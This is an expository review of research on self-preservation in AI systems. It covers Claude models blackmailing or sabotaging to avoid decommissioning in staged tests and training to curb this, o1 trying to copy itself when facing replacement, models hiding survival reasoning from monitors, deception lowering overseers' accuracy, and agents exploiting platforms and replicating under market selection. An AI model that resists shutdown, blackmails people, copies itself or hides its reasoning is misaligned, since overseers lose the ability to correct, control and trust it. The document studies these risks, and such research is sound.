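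Looking inside a model might also help distinguish a role from a belief. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes an experiment on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Suppressing internal features associated with deception and role-play made the model claim to have experiences more often, and strengthening them had the opposite effect. This counts against the view that the claims are an act. But the assistant that denies having experiences is also a character trained by developers, so suppressing role-play may have weakened the denial. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) instead examines internal activity to judge whether a model's statements about its own sentience are truthful. Both methods were designed for claims about experience, but researchers could adapt them to a model's claims that it fears shutdown.

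### Rewarding talk of survival

Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, trained for self-preservation more directly, using five small models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. They wrote 100 questions in ten categories, including the desire for self-preservation, the fear of death and resistance to being changed, and used 90 of them for training. During reinforcement learning, the original version of each model scored the answers by how strongly they expressed inner states.

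When Ishikawa and colleagues asked the trained Qwen3-4B whether the prospect of ceasing to exist made it anxious, it answered yes and called the awareness of mortality "a fundamental part of being human". Yet when asked whether they were human, the trained models still answered that they were AI systems. The remark about mortality reads like a borrowing from human writing, and the reward had favoured this sort of expression. The researchers did not test how the models behaved when facing shutdown, so the experiment is evidence that the models' way of speaking changed, but it leaves open whether anything else did.

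The study does provide some evidence about side effects. For comparison, the researchers reversed the reward and trained another set of models to be less human-like. They ran both kinds of training five times for each model and compared the two sets on tests of reasoning, planning, truthfulness and other abilities. Most differences were small. The models trained to express feelings scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower on a test of common misconceptions, but gave slightly more correct answers when a user suggested what to think.

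If the biological argument is right, people should be able to add or remove a late survival aim without disturbing a model's other abilities. These small differences are consistent with that, but they do not fully test it, because Ishikawa and colleagues compared two sets of altered models rather than instilling an aim and then training it out. Removal would also have been trivial, because they left the original weights unchanged and trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to them. Detaching the adapter restores the original model exactly.

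### Training Claude not to blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic instead tried to train Claude not to respond to staged emergencies with blackmail and similar misconduct. They began by training on near-copies of the test. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI system had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it or to avoid being shut down, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which the assistant behaved well. The table gives the average rate of misconduct across three tests where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

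| Fine-tuning examples | Approximate amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good conduct only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies, with more reasoning about ethics | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| The same kind, but more of them | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Examples of good conduct alone had surprisingly little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values were much more effective. The advice data went further from the test, because there the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only helped them to think it through. It matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. (The summary of the work rounds the remaining 1 per cent down to zero.)

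The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for it. Without this step, misconduct was 19 per cent, hardly lower than without the training. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated check of its conduct. Training on near-copies of a test can make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

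Sonnet 4.5 also showed almost no bias towards keeping itself in the two-role upgrade decisions of Migliarini and colleagues. Those decisions involve no blackmail, so the training may have generalised to them. But Sonnet 4.5 differed from other companies' models in many other ways, so nobody can tell from its score which part of its training was responsible.

#### Restraint or indifference

Training a model not to blackmail people may not remove its preference for survival. Before the training, models that chose blackmail often reasoned that decommissioning would prevent them from achieving the goal they had been given, which is nearly the same as the instrumental argument. After training on advice, a model in the same scenario considered blackmail, gossip, raising legitimate concerns and peaceful ways of preserving itself, then decided to comply. It wrote that a trustworthy AI accepts oversight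 decisions "even when they conflict with my preferences". In the earlier formula for the gain from avoiding shutdown, the training seems to have raised $v$, the value of compliance, without making survival worthless to the model. The passage does not show indifference to shutdown, though written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what caused a choice.

A test could offer the model harmless ways to stay in operation, for example by letting it choose whether to accept a replacement that would do the work equally well. If the model chose to stay as often as it did before training, the training would have taught it only restraint. If it no longer showed a preference for either system, the training would also have changed its preference for staying in operation.

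#### Documents, stories and reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behaved well, before teaching it to chat. This reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, with narration that showed a character setting boundaries or staying calm, and none were about blackmail. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise reduced misconduct by training a model on documents about its intended values before fine-tuning.

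To test whether such gains last through reinforcement learning, the researchers took four versions of a smaller Claude model and trained three of them on documents about the constitution. All four then underwent reinforcement learning in settings designed to discourage harmful behaviour. The benefits of the documents remained, and those three models ended up better than the fourth. However, the reinforcement learning encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents, so this was an easier test than training that rewards only success on difficult tasks. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

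These documents seem to have worked partly by changing a persona. After training, models answered differently when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought, so they had not fully identified with the character in the documents. This gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. One could rerun the blackmail test after training with the assistant under another name. If misconduct returned, the improvement was mainly limited to the Claude character. If it stayed low under many names and in many kinds of task, the model had changed more generally.

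#### A less optimistic assessment

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote *Interpretability team priorities update* on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had also found poor generalisation when they trained on near-copies of the test, but their advice data is evidence that training can generalise. Success on three staged tests and one broader check is not enough to show that a model will accept shutdown in the thousands of settings where people use it.

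Such training may also become harder to evaluate. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model like that could consider its own survival without mentioning it in the text that researchers read. The team therefore wants monitors that examine internal activity directly.

### Changing shutdown answers from the inside

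Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it is running and leaves its weights as they are. Nina Rimsky and colleagues had already tried it on answers about survival in 2024, using Llama 2. In the more recent experiment on Qwen3.5-0.8B, Farhad Davaripour tried to use it only where it was needed. From 24 practice scenarios in which the model chose between KEEP and STOP, Davaripour calculated the direction $v$ in which a small change to the activity in one layer would most increase the preference for KEEP. Steering then pushed the activity $h$ the other way:

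$$h' = h - a\,\lVert h\rVert\,v$$

Here $\lVert h\rVert$ is the size of the activity and $a$ is the strength of the push. A separate classifier first decided whether a scenario was about shutdown. If it was, and the model preferred KEEP, the program tried five strengths from 0.01 to 0.20 and used the weakest one that changed the answer to STOP while leaving the model able to give a valid answer.

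Steering seldom changed the model's answers from KEEP to STOP. It changed 2 of the 84 eligible KEEP answers in the final test and 2 of 39 in an earlier validation test, and it changed none of the model's choices in unrelated tasks. Davaripour presented every scenario twice, with the two options in opposite orders. In all four successful cases, the model had already chosen STOP when the options were in the other order, so steering removed an inconsistency that depended on their order. The method used a single direction in a single layer, and another direction might have worked better, so the failures do not show that a deep drive prevented the change.

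The original answers are more informative. Half of the shutdown scenarios were about stopping the model itself, and half were about stopping another process. Among the scenarios that the classifier recognised in the final test, the model chose KEEP in 33 of 68 answers about itself (49 per cent) and 51 of 76 about another process (67 per cent). The validation test showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The scenarios were not exact pairs, so their details may explain the difference, but there is no sign that the model favoured itself. A general reluctance to stop things that are running would explain its answers at least as well as self-preservation. A better test would describe each shutdown twice, changing only whether the model or another process was to be stopped.

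## Building survival and propagation in from the start

The models in those experiments had finished most of their training before anyone tried to give them an interest in survival or take one away. If the argument from biology is right, a lasting drive has to come from the process that forms the whole system. Researchers have built a tendency to survive or copy themselves into simple learning agents and into tiny programs that compete for computer memory. Some think market competition is building the same tendencies into commercial AI models without anyone intending it. The standard of comparison is the rat, which has mechanisms for staying alive at every level from DNA repair to planning.

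### Agents rewarded for staying in balance

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived the reward from the state of the learner's own body. They started from homeostasis, the process by which an animal keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other internal conditions within a tolerable range. If $h_{i,t}$ is the level of condition $i$ at time $t$ and $h_i^*$ is its ideal level, the body's distance from its ideal state is

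$$D(H_t)=\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert h_i^*-h_{i,t}\rvert^{\,n}\Bigr)^{1/m}$$

They call this distance the drive, so in their usage a drive is a quantity that rises and falls, not a standing disposition. Food, water or anything else that changes the body by $K_t$ earns a reward equal to the reduction in that distance:

$$r(H_t,K_t)=D(H_t)-D(H_t+K_t)$$

Suppose an agent is 6 units short of energy and 8 short of water. With $m=n=2$, $D$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, so it starts at $\sqrt{36+64}=10$. A meal that supplies 6 units of energy brings $D$ down to 8 and earns a reward of 2. A second identical meal leaves the agent with 6 units too much energy, which brings $D$ back up to 10 and earns −2. If the agent had not been thirsty, the first meal would have earned 6, so thirst makes food less rewarding, as it does in animals.

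If $n$ is greater than $m$ and both exceed 1, food is also worth more to a hungrier agent. With $n=4$, $m=2$ and energy as the only condition, an agent gets a reward of 11 for one unit of food when it is 6 units short of energy, and 3 when it is 2 units short.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises these rewards also minimises its deviations from the ideal over time, provided that it gives less weight to later rewards. Without that discount, gains and losses along the way cancel out, so an agent that nearly starved before recovering would score as well as one that ate regularly. Agents of this kind can also learn to take precautions. In one simulation, a cue came before a drug that lowers body temperature, and the agent learned to warm itself up in advance, as real animals do.

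*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes both later agents that work from camera images and a version that runs on a real robot. Some simulated agents learned to move their whole bodies simply because they had to reach food.

However, the formula doesn't reward survival itself. Suppose an agent in perfect balance will repeatedly drift one unit away and then return. It loses 1 point when it drifts and gains 1 when it returns, but if each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the cycle is worth −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. Being switched off while in balance is worth 0, so an agent that followed the formula strictly would choose to be switched off. The formula suits animals because their deaths usually involve conditions far outside the tolerable range. A machine can stop with a full battery, so its designers would have to count being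 off as a large deviation.

They would also have to decide how to weigh survival against work. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) suggests subtracting a penalty for internal imbalance from the task reward, so that success at the task cannot make up for serious internal damage. Subtraction alone does not guarantee this, because a large enough task reward would outweigh any fixed penalty.

#### Machines that can come to harm

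In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) argued that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as a goal of its own. They proposed building robots from soft materials, so that the robots would have vulnerable bodies to look after. They hoped that such robots would have something equivalent to feelings and would cope better with changing surroundings.

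A later experiment tested part of the idea in software. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) object that designers of earlier "homeostatic" systems told each system to keep an arbitrary number in range, but failure had no effect on the system itself. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and accepting a digit changed the network's learning rate. Digits from 5 to 9 raised the rate, and digits from 0 to 4 lowered it. At regular intervals, the program tested how the change would affect the network's accuracy on recent images, and accepted the digit only if accuracy improved. A network that misread the digits could therefore damage its own ability to learn.

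The researchers then kept swapping the labels of pairs of digits. With a swap every 100 images, a network with a fixed learning rate did little better than chance, while the vulnerable one kept learning. With no swaps, the vulnerable network was slightly less accurate. Man and colleagues did not compare it with standard methods that adjust the learning rate automatically, so the advantage may have come from the adjustable rate rather than the vulnerability. Only one number in the network was at risk, and nothing the network did could end its existence.

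*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) lists many more parts of a simulated agent that designers could make vulnerable. Damage could blur its sensors, low energy could weaken its motors, fatigue could disturb the settings that guide its decisions, its memories could decay, and heat could slow its computation. The agent could also die, by reaching a state from which nobody resets it. This design is closer to the rat than any of the working systems, but it is a plan for future experiments.

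Christov-Moore and colleagues expect such agents to learn to care about others whose survival is linked to their own. Yet in an experiment they cite, agents that could only observe a partner's needs did not help, while agents whose own drive function included the partner's deviations did. Concern for others may therefore have to be designed as deliberately as concern for oneself. They accept that an agent with an interest in persisting might resist shutdown. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, but offer no experiment that compares the two.

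### Programs that copy themselves

None of these agents reproduces. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes Tierra, an early system whose programs did. Its creator, Thomas Ray, wrote a short program that copied itself, and let the copies compete for memory and processor time on a simulated computer. Mutations produced new varieties, including parasites that exploited other programs. In a similar system called Avida, a program reserves new memory, writes a copy of itself there and splits off. Programs that perform extra calculations get more running time.

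In both systems a person wrote the first self-copying program. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started without one. The researchers filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each. Ten of the 256 possible byte values were commands in a very simple programming language, such as "move along" or "copy this byte", and most of the others did nothing. In each round, the computer joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, then separated the two halves. A running program could overwrite itself or its partner. The researchers set no goal and did not score the programs.

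In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the memory within 16,000 rounds. When such a program $S$ runs joined to any other string $F$, it overwrites that string with itself:

$$S + F \longrightarrow 2S$$

If every copy made another copy in each round, one program would fill the memory in 17 rounds, because $2^{17}=131{,}072$. In practice, other programs often destroy the first few copies. When the researchers planted a working self-copier, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of runs. Without a planted copier, a takeover happened that early in 3 out of 1,000 runs, so the successful programs were seldom present at the start.

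Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs kept rewriting one another. A team with some of the same members (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) has since revised this conclusion in *BFF*. The original experiment could detect a self-copier only after it had spread, but the new team's test can detect a single one. In the original system, the first self-copier appeared after about 5 million programs on average. Finding one by drawing random strings took about 29 million attempts when every byte value was equally likely, but only 94,000 with a mixture tuned to contain more commands. Interaction between programs is therefore necessary for self-copiers to spread, but it is not especially good at producing them.

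So propagation can begin by accident. Once a program happens to make copies that can make further copies, it becomes common without any designer or goal. But Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw self-copiers arise in a programming language with a single, more complicated instruction, probably because the shortest self-copier they could write in that language was 60 bytes long.

These programs meet part of the standard set by the rat. They became common by copying themselves, and they do so whenever they run, whatever string they are paired with. But usually only a few of a program's 64 bytes do the copying, and the rest may be filler. Nothing repairs a damaged program, and the software that executes it, its closest equivalent to a metabolism, is outside the program and never changes.

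In one version of the experiment, the programs shared one long strip of memory, and the computer started running at random points. Successful copiers tended to have something like a protective layer, a long stretch of useless code in front of the copying code. Starting in the middle of the copying code usually caused an error, and the researchers think the padding made this less likely but also reduced the number of copies. This is a very small example of selection adding a second survival mechanism to self-copying.

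### Selection among commercial models

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that AI systems undergo natural selection because they meet three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, some leave more descendants than others, and descendants resemble their parents. AI models differ, companies drop some and develop others, and new models inherit much from old ones. Competition rewards companies that hand over more decisions to AI. Hendrycks expects the most successful systems to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

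In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. Selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, meaning that nobody with foresight decides who reproduces. By their definition, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and it goes feral when it escapes that control. An AI system would go feral if it copied itself without supervision. Even then, selection would not be blind if an intelligent system planned its own successors.

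Boudry and Friederich stress that a domesticated AI system can still be dangerous, because an army might breed such systems for killing. Breeding also doesn't always remove an instinct for survival. In his blog version of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry notes that cattle and pigs still fight for their lives after thousands of years of domestication. Blind selection had already shaped their wild ancestors. Language models have no wild ancestors, but they learn from the writing of humans, who also evolved through blind selection.

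#### What breeders cannot see

Domestication is limited by how well people can judge what they are breeding. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that human breeders can act only on visible traits. They concede that AI systems are opaque, but argue that for most of history breeders succeeded without knowing any genetics, despite accidents such as potatoes turning poisonous. In their view, not knowing how a system works does not by itself favour selfishness.

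Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* how far a trait can change when nobody selects for it. They gave 20 agents arithmetic problems. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. They earned money for every answer. One of the two markets fined them for mistakes, and the other charged them for every token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded version of a successful agent's.

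| Market | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 → 383 |

The second market did not penalise accuracy, but shorter answers leave less room to work out a sum. The agents had no memory and never learned the rules, so they could not have planned the change. Random replacement did not reduce accuracy, so rewording the prompts does not explain the drop in accuracy.

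Something similar could happen to self-preservation, although the experiment did not involve it. Customers may well pay more for an agent that continues a long job despite crashes and interruptions. If such persistence tends to come with a reluctance to be stopped, selecting for persistence would also increase that reluctance, even though people chose every model that survived. Boudry and Friederich are right that opacity alone creates no pressure towards selfishness, but a link between these two traits would.

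*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* examines the same weakness mathematically. In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), good behaviour slows an AI system's reproduction, and people can compensate by giving extra resources to the systems they favour. If people direct this help too inaccurately, selection favours no good behaviour at all. A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose people give a benefit $B$ to each system they judge to be well behaved, their judgement is right with probability $a$, and behaving well costs $c$. A well-behaved system gains $aB-c$ on average and a badly behaved one gains $(1-a)B$, so good behaviour spreads only if

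$$a > \frac{1}{2}+\frac{c}{2B}$$

With $B=10$ and $c=2$, people have to be right more than 60 per cent of the time. A system that hides its bad behaviour lowers $a$, the share of the time they are right. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system needs selfish aims before it has any reason to hide them, so deception cannot explain where the aims came from. That is a fair point about origins, but deception could still protect selfish aims the system picked up from its training text.

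Other researchers are more worried than Boudry. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. As a safeguard, they propose complete and centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to a press release from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN. They and Boudry therefore agree about the danger of feral AI and differ mainly over how near it is.

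#### Models and personas that people liked

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested that they missed the older model's warmth. OpenAI restored it to paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Its popularity kept it available for about six more months, without the model having to do anything to prevent its removal. The case fits domestication better than Hendrycks's account, since OpenAI decided both to restore the model and to retire it. But human control was divided, because users and the company wanted different things.

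Spore.fun, an experiment launched in 2024, gives popularity a more direct role. Its agents are language models with their own social-media accounts and digital wallets, and they issue tokens that people can buy. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent produces two offspring when the market value of its tokens reaches a threshold, and token holders vote on the offspring's traits. If the value falls too low, the agent "dies" and its remaining money goes to its parent. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a simpler system, in which programs sell digital collectibles and the most popular programs leave the most offspring.

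According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), some Spore.fun agents died out, descendants came to behave differently from one another, and agents exploited the rules of the platforms they used. Hendrycks predicts this kind of exploitation because it benefits the agent whether or not anyone wants it. But exploiting a platform to raise money is very different from resisting deletion. People also wrote the rules for birth and death and voted on the offspring, so the agents were only partly free of human control.

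### Being able to copy oneself and being disposed to

A self-copying string in the *Computational Life* experiments copies itself automatically, so its ability to copy and its disposition to copy are the same thing. A language model can have one without the other. Asking a model to copy its weights to another machine tests its ability, but success is no more evidence of a drive to copy itself than it would be in a backup program. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that all the technical parts needed to build an AI agent that earns its own money and copies itself already exist.

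To test whether a capable model has a drive to copy itself, evaluators would have to give it many different tasks and the means to copy itself, without ever mentioning copying. They would also have to make sure that copying did not help with the tasks, since a model may copy itself just to finish its work. A model with such a drive would keep copying itself across unrelated tasks and roles. Apollo Research's test of OpenAI's o1 did not meet these conditions, because the model was facing replacement when it tried to copy itself.

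A model can propagate without a drive to do so, or even the ability to copy itself. Companies copy popular models onto thousands of machines, and users can pass on a persona by sharing the prompt that produces it. But if models able to copy themselves ever ran without supervision, selection could turn a slight tendency to copy into a strong one, even if none had a drive to propagate. If two varieties start in equal numbers and grow through copying, one by 1 per cent a day and the other by 2 per cent, the second will be about 36 times as common as the first after a year, provided that the copies inherit the tendency and nothing removes them.

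### How close these systems come to a rat

No language model, homeostatic agent or digital organism meets the "every level" standard. The homeostatic agents regulate a few quantities, but their processors and stored weights do not maintain themselves. The self-copying programs reproduce but repair nothing. Selection among commercial models acts on the behavior of whole systems, and any protection their weights have against damage comes from the companies that store and back them up. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also predicts that people will, at least initially, keep deciding which lines of AI systems receive computing power.

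Xenobots, which *Mortal Computation* (2023) describes as small machines made of frog cells that can carry a load, work together and heal themselves, come much closer. Living cells already have membranes, metabolism and DNA repair, so the builders did not have to invent the lower levels of self-maintenance. An electronic machine with the same depth of self-maintenance would need components that repair and replace themselves, which no training objective can supply.
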